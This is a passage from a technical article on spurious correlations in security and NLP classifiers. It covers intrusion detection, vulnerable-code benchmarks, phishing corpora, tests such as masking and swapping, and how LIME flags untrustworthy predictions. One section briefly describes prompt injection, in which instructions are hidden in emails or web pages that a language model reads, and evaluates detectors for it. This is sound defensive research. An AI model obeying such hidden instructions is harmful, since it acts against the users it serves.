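As with email headers, whether a field is acceptable depends on where the classifier will run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the server name may be valid evidence for identifying an application but is fragile evidence for detecting malware, because malware writers can change it. They also note that addresses may be useful in an industrial network with a fixed layout. Wickramasinghe and colleagues advise against using any addresses or ports. This advice is sensible for a public benchmark or a product meant for many networks, but too strict for a monitor that protects one factory and can be retrained when the equipment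 changes.

Some fields become more useful in a different form. The difference between successive sequence numbers reflects the length of a packet, and the difference between timestamps reflects the time between packets. Neither difference depends on the random starting value or the date of the recording. The spam feature "contains the recipient's address in encoded form" works in much the same way.

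Cleaning the headers cannot fix an unrealistic recording, however. Arp and colleagues examined a two-hour recording of the Mirai malware spreading through a small network, in which all harmless traffic seems to stop when the attack begins. Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from neural networks, computes 115 features for each packet. The researchers compared it with a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count falls outside

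Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1),

where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in clean traffic. With false alarms on 0.1% of harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. This does not make counting packets a good defence. A real infection would probably be a tiny part of a network's traffic, and the count would hardly move.

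### Vulnerable code

Source code also contains incidental patterns that classifiers looking for security flaws can exploit. Arp and colleagues studied VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for errors in how programs handle buffers, the blocks of memory in which they store data. The dataset had 39,757 pieces of code, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. Certain buffer sizes occurred almost only in the safe code, which contained 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32.

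Those sizes cannot explain much of VulDeePecker's performance, because they are rare and the system replaces numbers with placeholders such as "INT1" before passing the code to the network. Stronger evidence comes from the researchers' scores for how much each symbol contributed to the predictions. Brackets, commas and placeholders were among the most important, although they are common in safe and vulnerable code alike. A linear support vector machine that used runs of up to three symbols also did better than VulDeePecker, finding 96.3% of the vulnerable pieces of code compared with 81.8%, at the same false alarm rate of 2.9%.

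VulDeePecker was designed to follow the order of a whole piece of code, which this benchmark evidently does not require. But a run of three symbols could include part of a dangerous operation, so it is not necessarily an artefact.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, went further and discarded the order of the code altogether. They trained a set of decision trees on nothing but the number of times each word occurs in a function (a named block of code) and compared its F-scores with the best published ones. The third column below, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset, gives the F-score for calling every function vulnerable:

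| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Calling all vulnerable | Word counts | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is striking. On Devign, word counts had a slightly lower F-score than calling every function vulnerable, and the best model only slightly beat that baseline. Accuracy is more informative for Devign. Word counts reached 63%, compared with 52% for calling every function safe and 68% for the best model. On DiverseVul, word counts were nearly useless.

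BigVul's labels help explain how word counts can do so well on it. The dataset's creators labelled a function vulnerable if a security patch had changed it. Two of the researchers checked 100 such functions and found that only 39 contained the vulnerability. Most of the others had changed for incidental reasons, such as a repaired function needing an extra argument. A model with an F-score of 0.96 must be reproducing most of these wrong labels, so it has learned to recognise code that security patches change. It could do this from the names of projects and components alone if patches are concentrated in a few of them, but the researchers did not test this.

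Risse and colleagues also checked functions from the other two datasets, and found that none of the 151 vulnerabilities they confirmed could be established from the function alone. For instance, dividing by a number that might be zero is harmless if the rest of the program always checks the number first. They conclude that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores.

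That claim is too strong, because code can make a vulnerability more likely without proving that there is one. For example, a function that copies data without checking its length is riskier than one that checks. The researchers say they have not proved that the leading models rely on spurious features, but their results do show that a high score on BigVul is poor evidence that a model understands code.

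Systems that identify the author of a program have a similar weakness. Arp and colleagues tested two of them on 1,632 files by 204 entrants in a programming competition. Many entrants paste a personal template into every file and leave parts of it unused. Removing the unused code from the test files cut the accuracy of both systems by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files, accuracy was only 6% below the original level for one system and 7% for the other, so the systems could learn other signs of authorship.

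### Prompts to language models

Some newer security classifiers look for attacks in text sent to a language model. One such attack is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Some of these classifiers react to individual words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. A detector called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while several other detectors flagged few or none. NotInject includes these words by design, but *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also found false alarms on security-related prompts from public sources.

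In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well classifiers that detect prompt attacks work on datasets they weren't trained on. He trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it read about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When he left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, this fell to 91.2%. With three other language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

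One of the harmless sources was Enron's email. The classifier correctly classified 99.2% of Enron messages as harmless when its training data included other Enron messages, but flagged 17% as attacks when Enron was left out of the training data.

The datasets make shortcuts easy to learn, as in the mixed-source spam collections. Six of the 17 test sources contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset with 89% accuracy from the same internal activity. But the gap could also have other causes, because leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a particular kind of attack, and even a classifier that used no shortcuts would do worse without those examples.

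Fomin tried to isolate the shortcuts by breaking the model's internal activity into more interpretable features. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight when he left out one of the datasets. But removing these 14 changed the overall score by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. He does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

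## Testing for reliance by changing the data

A suspicious feature, such as one of Fomin's 14, raises three separate questions: whether it is correlated with the label in the training data, whether the classifier uses it, and whether that use makes the classifier fail on data from elsewhere. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A classifier may ignore a feature that predicts the label very well, and a spam filter that relies on a mailing list's header line can work well as long as it only serves that list.

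Six common tests address these questions by changing the data and measuring the effect. Two need only the dataset, two probe a trained classifier, and two measure how badly the classifier can fail.

### Predicting the source

The first test is to replace each example's label with the name of its source, train a classifier to predict that name, and measure its accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy is a warning sign if the sources differ in their share of spam. *Déjà Vu* (2018) credits Torralba and Efros with showing in 2011 that a simple classifier can tell with high accuracy which dataset an image comes from.

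A control experiment shows that such success is not just memorisation. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) describes randomly dividing one image collection into several pretend datasets and training a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise which pretend dataset each training image belonged to, but this did not help it classify new images. So when a network can match new images to the real datasets they came from, those datasets must differ systematically.

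A difference between sources need not be an artefact. Ling-Spam is easy to recognise partly because its ham is about linguistics. The result is also hard to interpret if each source has only one label, because a filter that recognised spam purely by its content would then also identify the source perfectly. It is safer to predict the source of the ham and the source of the spam separately.

Finding information in a classifier's internal activity does not show that the classifier uses it. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and measured how well the networks' internal activity predicted the patient's age. In one training set, patients with the condition were on average 11.2 years older than those without it, and in another, the researchers had removed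 this difference. They then compared networks from the two sets whose activity predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 47% per decade of life in networks trained on the first set, but by only 1.6% in those trained on the second.

Automatic detectors of encoded attributes can also raise false alarms. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, tested 12 of them on artificial data and found that three always reported a shortcut, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to report a shortcut eliminated the false alarms. However, four other detectors never reported anything because the artificial data lacked information they needed. Since three always counted towards the seven, the rule required a positive result from only four of the remaining five.

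### Training on the suspect feature alone

The second test asks how well the suspect feature predicts the label by itself. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test set.

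In the invented spam filter, a classifier given only the header line would score 98.5%. Cherepanov and colleagues ran much the same test with three packet fields. The mutual-information ranking of packet fields gives similar information without training a classifier.

A low score from a model that reads only part of the input does not mean the dataset is free of artefacts, as Feng and colleagues showed with SNLI. Each SNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that the premise may imply, contradict or leave open. Feng and colleagues added a code word to each sentence so that only the combination revealed the label. For example, A with B meant "implies" but A with F meant "contradicts". A model that reads both sentences can get every label right from the codes, but the codes do not help a model that reads only one.

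They also looked for hidden patterns in the real SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis was 70.1% accurate, compared with 88.3% for a model given both sentences. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only model's accuracy to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the examples it had got wrong. The researchers call this an artefact because a single noun looks useless to a person, but that is debatable. In one of their examples, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is that a boy is crying. People usually smile for cameras, so "contradicts" is a sensible guess.

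A high score from part of the input does not prove that a model trained on the full input ignores the rest. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that simpler models could classify from the hypothesis alone or from word patterns. They left those cues unchanged and rewrote the rest of the input so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the context would repeat its old answer and be wrong. They made 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task, and used them to test RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the full inputs.

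RoBERTa was right on 75% to 90% of the edited examples for every kind of label change except one. Its accuracy was 42% on SNLI pairs where the original premise left the hypothesis open and the edited premise implied it. The second half of the paper's title is therefore a little too strong, but the researchers' conclusion is sound. They call good scores from partial inputs "agnostic warning signs", meaning that the scores show a model might be ignoring the context but don't prove it.

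### Masking the feature

Testing whether a trained classifier uses a feature requires changing the input while keeping the classifier fixed. In masking, researchers delete the feature from the test examples and count how many predictions change. This count can easily mislead because it also depends on how the classifier treats a missing feature.

In the invented spam filter, the absence of the header line adds 3.90 to a message's score, and the body cue adds or subtracts 1.73. If we delete the line from every message, every message scores at least 3.90 − 1.73 = 2.17. Since a positive score means spam, the filter labels all mail as spam, and its accuracy falls from 98.5% to 50%.

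Suppose a second filter has the same weights but counts only what a message contains, so a missing header line adds nothing. After the deletion, the body cue decides every message, and accuracy is 85%.

Both designs are common. Stanford NLP's *The Bernoulli model* explains that one form of naive Bayes takes the absence of each word into account, while absent words have no effect in the multinomial form. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* notes that the literature on spam does not always acknowledge that there are several forms. The newsgroup demonstration added up the weights of the words a post contained, so the absence of deleted headers could not count as evidence.

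The first filter did learn something from the body of the messages, despite the 50% accuracy. Masked messages still score 5.6 if the body points to spam and 2.2 if it points to ham, so moving the threshold from 0 to 4 would bring accuracy back to 85%. Anyone who masks a feature should therefore also check how well the scores rank spam above ham.

Deletion also misses much of the first filter's reliance on the header. Deleting the line changes the prediction for 98% of ham but only 1% of spam, because the other 99% of spam never had it. The filter still classifies those messages as spam because the header is absent, and would classify any of them as ham if the line were added.

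Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, raise the more general objection that a model's answer to a masked input may reflect how it behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data, rather than what it relies on. Retraining on masked data avoids the unfamiliar inputs but produces a different model, so it measures how much the feature adds to performance, not how much the original model used it. Without the header, a retrained version of the first filter would score 85%, which is 13.5 points below the original, whereas deleting the header lowers the existing filter's score by 48.5 points.

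### Swapping the feature

Swapping replaces a feature with its value from another example, so that each altered input contains only familiar parts. In the table below, "shuffled" means that the header line's presence or absence comes from a random message of either class, and "swapped" means that it comes from a random message of the opposite class:

| Change to the test messages | Accuracy if absence counts | Accuracy if only presence counts |
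|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 91.9% |
| Line deleted from all | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| Line shuffled | 50.0% | 67.7% |
| Line swapped between ham and spam | 1.5% | 43.4% |

The second filter loses 48 points when the header is swapped but only seven when it is deleted. Swapping adds the line to spam, which pushes those messages strongly towards ham, and deletion doesn't test this effect. Deletion alone would therefore suggest that the filter hardly relies on the header.

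The most relevant row depends on where the filter will run. At the invented company, where 95% of all mail lacks the line, the two filters would be 50% and 83% accurate, close to their accuracy when the line is deleted. If spammers began to send their messages through the mailing list, the bottom row would be a better guide.

Elazar and colleagues built a swap test for tasks whose inputs have two parts. For sentence pairs, they take the examples for which the model predicts "implies" or "contradicts" and replace each premise with the premise of another example chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should neither imply nor contradict each other, so a model that uses both should change its prediction. The score is the share of predictions that change, averaged over five replacements per example.

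On MNLI, a larger collection of sentence pairs, models trained on the hypothesis alone reached up to 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common label. Models trained on both sentences changed their answers after only 47% to 82% of the swaps, so they often ignored the premise. On three sets of reading comprehension questions, part of the input was an even better predictor, with accuracy 32 to 71 points higher than always giving the most common answer. Models trained on the full input still changed their answers more than 95% of the time. The models therefore relied on a strong correlation in MNLI but apparently not in the reading comprehension questions.

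A model can pass this test by using a different shortcut. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only counts shared words would score almost perfectly, since random pairs share few words. That could explain some of the high scores on reading comprehension, where a random passage seldom mentions the subject of the question.

The test also depends on the swap changing the correct answer. The researchers checked 50 swapped examples from each dataset and found that the answer had changed in 92% to 100% of them, except in SNLI, where it had changed in only 70%. They left SNLI out. Its premises are photo captions about similar people and scenes, so two random sentences often seem to describe the same person and contradict each other. Email headers avoid this problem because swapping a routing line does not change what the message is about.

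### Leaving out a source

One can directly measure how a classifier fails on unseen sources by leaving each source out of training in turn and testing the classifier on it, as Fomin did with prompt attacks. Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024) found in *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?* that features for recognising phishing links often depend on the dataset, even when the datasets describe links by the same features.

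A large drop in accuracy does not show which feature caused it, and the source left out may just be harder to classify. To check whether difficulty explains the drop, one can train a second classifier on the same amount of data, including some examples from the missing source, and test both classifiers on the rest of that source.

A small drop is reassuring only if the sources are independent. If two collections took their spam from the same archive, leaving one out does not remove that archive's peculiarities from the training data.

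### Measuring worst-group accuracy

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires only one source, but one must name the suspect feature in order to form the groups. Suppose that a classifier's accuracy within each group stays the same wherever it runs, and only the mix of groups changes. Its accuracy in an environment e is then

accuracy in e = Σ (share of group g in e) × (accuracy in group g).

This average cannot be lower than the accuracy of the worst group, so worst-group accuracy is a lower bound for every such environment. For the invented filter the bound is 0%, and its accuracy would fall that low in an environment where all ham lacked the line and all spam carried it.

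The estimate is often imprecise because the groups that matter are small. In a balanced test of 10,000 messages from the invented filter's training source, only 50 would be spam with the header line. If a classifier classified 60% of these correctly, the standard error would be about seven percentage points.

A classifier can also score poorly on one group for reasons other than a shortcut. Brown and colleagues studied a classifier of skin conditions that was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so the classifier might have been using age as a shortcut. To test this, the researchers trained many versions that encoded age more or less strongly. If age were a shortcut, the versions that encoded it more strongly should have been less fair. For acne, the correlation between age encoding and fairness was −0.177, which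 was not statistically significant, so they concluded that a shortcut did not seem to be the cause. But their original chest X-ray data gave a correlation of −0.224, which they counted as evidence of a shortcut. The two values are so close that the acne result is better read as inconclusive.

### Six phishing corpora

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, applied several of these tests to the same data. They used six public email collections, namely CEAS_08, Enron, Ling, Nazario, Nigerian Fraud and SpamAssassin, and two linear classifiers that counted words with the TF-IDF scheme:

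| Test | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at identifying the source | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| F-score for phishing on the collection left out | 0.820 to 0.899 | 0.761 to 0.891 |

The first row shows that a phishing detector could learn to recognise the collections almost perfectly. The second shows that detectors trained on five collections still work to some extent on the sixth, so they cannot depend on recognising collections alone. Neither row measures how much the detectors use the differences between collections, so the researchers inspected the most influential words and masked some of them. They concluded that the detectors rely partly on dates, headers, web addresses, domains, and names that mark a collection. Some of these may be legitimate evidence, since a phishing message usually needs a link.

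Detectors trained on a single collection were much less consistent, and their F-scores varied widely from one pair of collections to another. Pooling probably helps because a feature that identifies any one source predicts the label less well when the training data contain several sources of each kind.

The F-scores are hard to compare because, as with the vulnerable code, they depend on how common the positive class is. If a share π of the messages are phishing, labelling everything as phishing gives

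F = 2π / (1 + π).

A useless rule that labels every message as phishing has an F-score of 0.67 when half the messages are phishing and 0.89 when 80% are. Nazario and Nigerian Fraud originally contained only malicious mail, so the rule would score 1 on them. An F-score of 0.82 could therefore indicate a good detector on one collection and a poor one on another.

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also varied the share of phishing. Detectors trained on mostly phishing mail still caught most of it at a fixed threshold, but missed far more when the number of alerts was limited. Those trained on little phishing were too cautious about flagging it when it was common. A detector can therefore do badly on a new source because the share of phishing differs, even if it doesn't rely on any artefact.

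### Automating the search

To test a particular feature, someone must first suspect it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated both the search for suspect features and the test of whether a model uses them. Its main experiment looked for shortcuts in RoBERTa and a similar network, BERT, both trained on MNLI.

The method starts by showing a language model small batches of training examples without their labels. The model proposes superficial patterns and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One line checks whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word. Running the code finds every example that matches. Ravuru and Srivastava collected 625 candidates, and 172 remained after a second language model checked the code and a program merged near-duplicates.

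The program then calculates an odds ratio for every pattern and label, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 pairs, and some would appear strongly associated by chance. The program therefore keeps a pair only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and both conditions also hold on a separate 30% of the sample. It also drops patterns that are nearly universal or predict too weakly, groups those that tend to occur together, and keeps the ten with the best overall scores.

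The first two steps examine only the data. The third quickly screens the model, using examples where the pattern is present but its associated label is wrong. If the model predicts that label more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent, it may be relying on the pattern. All ten patterns passed this screening.

The fourth step tests this by intervention. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and the second language model judges whether the label still holds. Rejected edits go back for another attempt. For each accepted edit, the program computes

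Δp = P(label | edited example) − P(label | original example),

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the pattern. The pattern counts as used if the average drop is more than three percentage points and statistically significant.

Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Half of them are listed here, with the average change for BERT:

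| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Left open | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
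| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. The general point is right, but this row is weak support for it. The average change is almost the same as for negation, but negation passed the test with 421 edited examples and this pattern had only 27. The researchers calculate that a test this small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. The fourth row is better evidence. With 78 edits, BERT's predictions shifted clearly while RoBERTa's hardly changed, although both models had learned from the same data.

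### How far the edits can be trusted

A drop in probability indicates a shortcut only if the edit preserves the label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, 50 of sentence pairs and 50 of online comments from a second experiment, and found that 94 had kept their label. Five of the six failures were sentence pairs in which the edit had softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely".

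This error rate is large compared with the effects. If 10% of the edits changed the correct label, a classifier that used no shortcuts and classified every sentence correctly would have its probability for the old label drop from about 1 to about 0 on those edits. That is an average change of −10 points across all edits, so it would fail a test whose limit is three points. The actual bias is probably smaller, because the reviewer counted borderline cases as failures. RoBERTa's near-zero response to the pattern in the fourth row also suggests that most edits for that pattern were sound. Still, the changes of 11 points or more are much more convincing than those of seven or eight.

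The test gave a different result for film reviews. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" correlated strongly with the labels, but none of the five patterns tested on one dataset and none of the eight on another passed. The average changes were −0.3 and −0.7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. They overstate the result when they say that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. An edit that must keep a review positive may replace "excellent" with another word of praise, so the result shows only that BERT does not depend on particular words of praise.

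In the task of recognising toxic online comments, all ten patterns passed for both networks. They included mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, and removing these lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, 67 points. However, an edit can easily remove what made a comment toxic, and the reviewer checked only five edits per pattern. If a comment contained several patterns, the edits also removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on that pattern's own effect. When the researchers removed only one pattern per edit, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

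### Using the patterns for repair

The same lines of code can divide the training data into the groups that several repair methods need. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading clue, BERT's accuracy rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points. On the online comments, ordinary training gave BERT an average accuracy of 92.6% but a worst-group accuracy of 59.0%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% and lowered the average to 91.0%. An earlier study with hand-labelled groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%.

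Much of this gain was possible without the language model's patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced them with single words chosen for their association with the label, and applied the same statistical filter, worst-group accuracy reached 68.2%. With another repair method, single words without the filter reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for the language model's patterns. Testing whether the classifier used each pattern also added little to the repair. Last-layer retraining with all ten patterns gave 70.7%, 1.2 points less than with the nine that passed the stricter test, and results varied by more than that between training runs.

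For spam, the method would be easiest to apply to headers, since a line of code can detect a header line and remove it without changing the message's meaning. To catch a filter that relies on the line's absence, one could add a pattern that matches messages without the line and an edit that inserts it. However, the method cannot find shortcuts that nobody can express as a short rule, such as topic or writing style.

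## How LIME marks a prediction as untrustworthy

LIME (*local interpretable model-agnostic explanations*) starts from a single prediction and lists the words that most influenced it, whereas automated searches for shortcuts look through the dataset for patterns that might be suspect. A person reading LIME's list can notice a bad feature, such as "Posting", without having suspected it beforehand. The explanation is "local" because it covers only one input and variations on it, and the method is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

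### The algorithm

For text, LIME takes a document, a classifier and a number K, the largest number of words the explanation may contain. It then follows these steps:

1. Copy the document and delete a random selection of its words, removing every occurrence of each.
2. Run the classifier on the copy and record the probability it gives to the class of interest.
3. Give the copy a closeness score, which is higher the fewer words it has lost.
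4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
5. Choose K words and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of those words are present. Errors on close copies count for more.
6. Report the K words with their weights in the linear model.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of a document x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

where the loss L is the weighted squared error

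L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the copies, and the symbols have these meanings:

- z is the text of a copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which of the document's words it still contains.
- f(z) is the probability that the classifier gives to the class of interest.
- G is the set of linear models. Each g in G computes g(z′) = w · z′, the sum of the weights w of the words present. The software also adds a constant.
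- π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) is the closeness score, where D is a distance between texts and σ, the width, sets how quickly the score falls.
- Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more.

LIME picks the K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, because trying every set of K words would take too long. It then fits the weights of the chosen words by least squares. Explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop.

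Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what the released software does. It makes 5,000 copies by default, and the number of distinct words it deletes from each is equally likely to be anything from one to all of them. The closeness score depends only on the share t of distinct words deleted:

closeness = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25 by default.

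A copy missing a tenth of its words scores 0.98, one missing half scores 0.50, and one missing nine tenths scores 0.02. "Local" is a loose description, since a copy missing half its words still counts about half as much as a nearly complete one.

### A worked example

A worked example for the software uses a random forest of 500 trees, trained on the atheism and Christianity newsgroups with their headers left in. It gives one post from alt.atheism a probability of 0.414 of being Christian, so it classifies the post correctly. With K = 6, LIME returns these weights:

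| Word | Weight towards "Christian" |
|---|---|
| Posting | −0.157 |
| Host | −0.132 |
| NNTP | −0.097 |
| edu | −0.051 |
| have | −0.011 |
| There | −0.010 |

None of the six words is about religion, and the four with the largest weights come from the header.

If the weights are accurate, removing "Posting" and "Host" should raise the probability of "Christian" by 0.157 + 0.132 = 0.29, to about 0.70. It actually rises by 0.27, to 0.684, and the predicted class changes from atheism to Christianity. Some of the small discrepancy may arise because the check set the two words' values to zero and left the other values alone, whereas LIME deletes words from the text, which rescales the values of all the remaining words.

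### The definition and the simulated test

Ribeiro and colleagues define a prediction as *untrustworthy* if removing the features the user distrusts, such as newsgroup headers or leaked data, from the input changes the predicted class. Otherwise, the prediction is trustworthy. If the user distrusts "Posting" and "Host", the forest's prediction is untrustworthy.

They then tested whether someone who saw only an explanation would reach the same verdict. The data were 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, which classifiers had to label as positive or negative. Each classifier trained on 1,600 reviews and was tested on the other 400. In each of 100 runs, the researchers declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy. They got the true verdict on each prediction by removing all those features and running the classifier again.

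The simulated user had only LIME's explanation, which used ten words (K = 10) and 15,000 copies of each review. The user subtracted the weights of any untrustworthy words from the linear model's score, and distrusted the prediction if this changed the linear model's class.

The researchers compared LIME with three other ways of choosing up to ten words. The Parzen method fits a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and picks the words to which that approximation is most sensitive. The greedy method deletes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. The third method picks words at random. The table gives F-scores in percent, with trustworthy predictions as the positive class. The random forest used averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other classifiers used the words themselves.

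| Reviews | Classifier | LIME | Parzen | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Logistic regression | 96.6 | 84.0 | 53.7 | 14.6 |
| Books | Nearest neighbours | 94.5 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 14.8 |
| Books | Random forest | 96.2 | 94.3 | 45.0 | 14.7 |
| Books | Support vector machine | 96.7 | 92.3 | 53.3 | 14.7 |
| DVDs | Logistic regression | 96.6 | 87.0 | 52.4 | 14.2 |
| DVDs | Nearest neighbours | 91.8 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 14.3 |
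| DVDs | Random forest | 96.1 | 94.2 | 46.6 | 14.5 |
| DVDs | Support vector machine | 95.6 | 87.3 | 55.1 | 14.4 |

The last two columns exaggerate LIME's advantage because the simulated user applied a stricter rule to the greedy and random methods. These methods give no weights, so the user distrusted a prediction if even one untrustworthy word appeared in its explanation. Ten randomly chosen words are all trustworthy only about 6% of the time (0.75 to the tenth power), so under this rule the user rejected nearly every prediction. The comparison with Parzen is fair because the user applied the same rule to both methods, and LIME leads by 1.9 to 12.6 points.

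LIME's scores are also hard to judge on their own, because the paper does not report how many predictions were trustworthy. If 90% were, a user who trusted every prediction without reading any explanation would score 94.7.

### What the verdict means

Whether a prediction is untrustworthy in this sense is a separate matter from whether it is wrong. The forest was right about the post from alt.atheism. How often flagged predictions are right depends on where the classifier runs, as the invented spam filter shows. Take the version that counts only what a message contains, and suppose the user distrusts the mailing list's header line. Removing the line changes the prediction only if the line is present and the body points to spam:

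| | Mail like the training mail | Mail at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all predictions flagged | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Share of flagged predictions that are correct | 95% | 15% |

Rejecting the flagged predictions would mostly discard correct answers on mail like the training mail. At the company, most flagged predictions are wrong, but about seven in eight of the filter's errors there are not flagged, mainly because the body clue is wrong 15% of the time.

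The other version of the filter is more troubling. It sends most of the company's ham to the spam folder because the header line is missing. These messages have no header line to remove, so every one of these predictions counts as trustworthy. LIME would not expose the problem either, because its copies contain only words already in the document. It can show that "Posting" was present, but not that its absence affected the prediction.

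The definition is also not based on changes in confidence. If removing the header lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51, the class stays the same, so the prediction still counts as trustworthy.

The simulation also assumes that the user knows which features are bad. Someone with a complete list of them would not need LIME, because they could delete those features and run the classifier again, as the researchers did to obtain the true verdicts. LIME is useful to people who have no list but would recognise a bad feature when they saw it, and the simulation assumes that users can do this.

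People do not always recognise bad features. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post, LIME repeatedly selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The researchers judged all three words relevant and thought they made the model seem very credible. But "sternlight" is evidently the name of a regular participant and "netcom" an internet provider, so both are the kind of feature that does not generalise beyond the newsgroup.

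A user can also be too distrustful. In another worked example for the software, naive Bayes sorts posts into all 20 newsgroups and correctly assigns one to alt.atheism. The words that count most towards that class are "Caused", "Rice" and "Genocide". "Rice" is the name of a university, but the other two seem to come from the Subject line, which is legitimate evidence. A user who distrusted everything in the header would reject all three. When the classifier is retrained on posts without headers, signatures and quotations, it assigns this post to the Christian newsgroup, though the post then has little text left to judge.

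### Words that stand in for one another

LIME deletes words independently, but artefacts often come in groups. "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" are parts of one header line, so a post normally has all three or none. A classifier might give "atheism" a probability of 1 if a post contains any of the three, and 0 otherwise. If the user distrusts all three, the classifier's predictions of atheism are untrustworthy.

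LIME would underestimate the combined effect of three interchangeable words. In a long post at the default settings, about 93% of the altered copies, weighted by closeness to the original, still contain at least one of the words, so the classifier's answer rarely changes and each word gets a fitted weight of only about 0.16. The linear model scores the original post at 1.08 and the post without the three words at 0.59. This is still above one half, so a user who followed the rule in the simulation would wrongly trust the prediction. With only two interchangeable words, the predicted score would be 0.36 and the user would correctly distrust the prediction.

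The simulated test seldom made every feature in a given group untrustworthy. The researchers declared a quarter of the features untrustworthy at random, so any particular group of three had only a 1.6% chance of being included in full. In real headers, however, all the words are suspect together. The test's high scores are therefore weaker evidence about headers, the example that motivated it, than they seem.

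The random forest in the worked example was a less extreme case, since LIME's weights predicted the effect of removing two header words quite well. One easy remedy is to have LIME delete whole header lines instead of single words, which is possible because it can delete any component that a person can understand. In the imagined classifier, that one line would receive a weight of about 1. Another easy remedy is to use LIME only to find suspicious words, then delete them all and run the classifier again. This takes a single extra query and avoids relying on the linear model.

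### Faithfulness and stability

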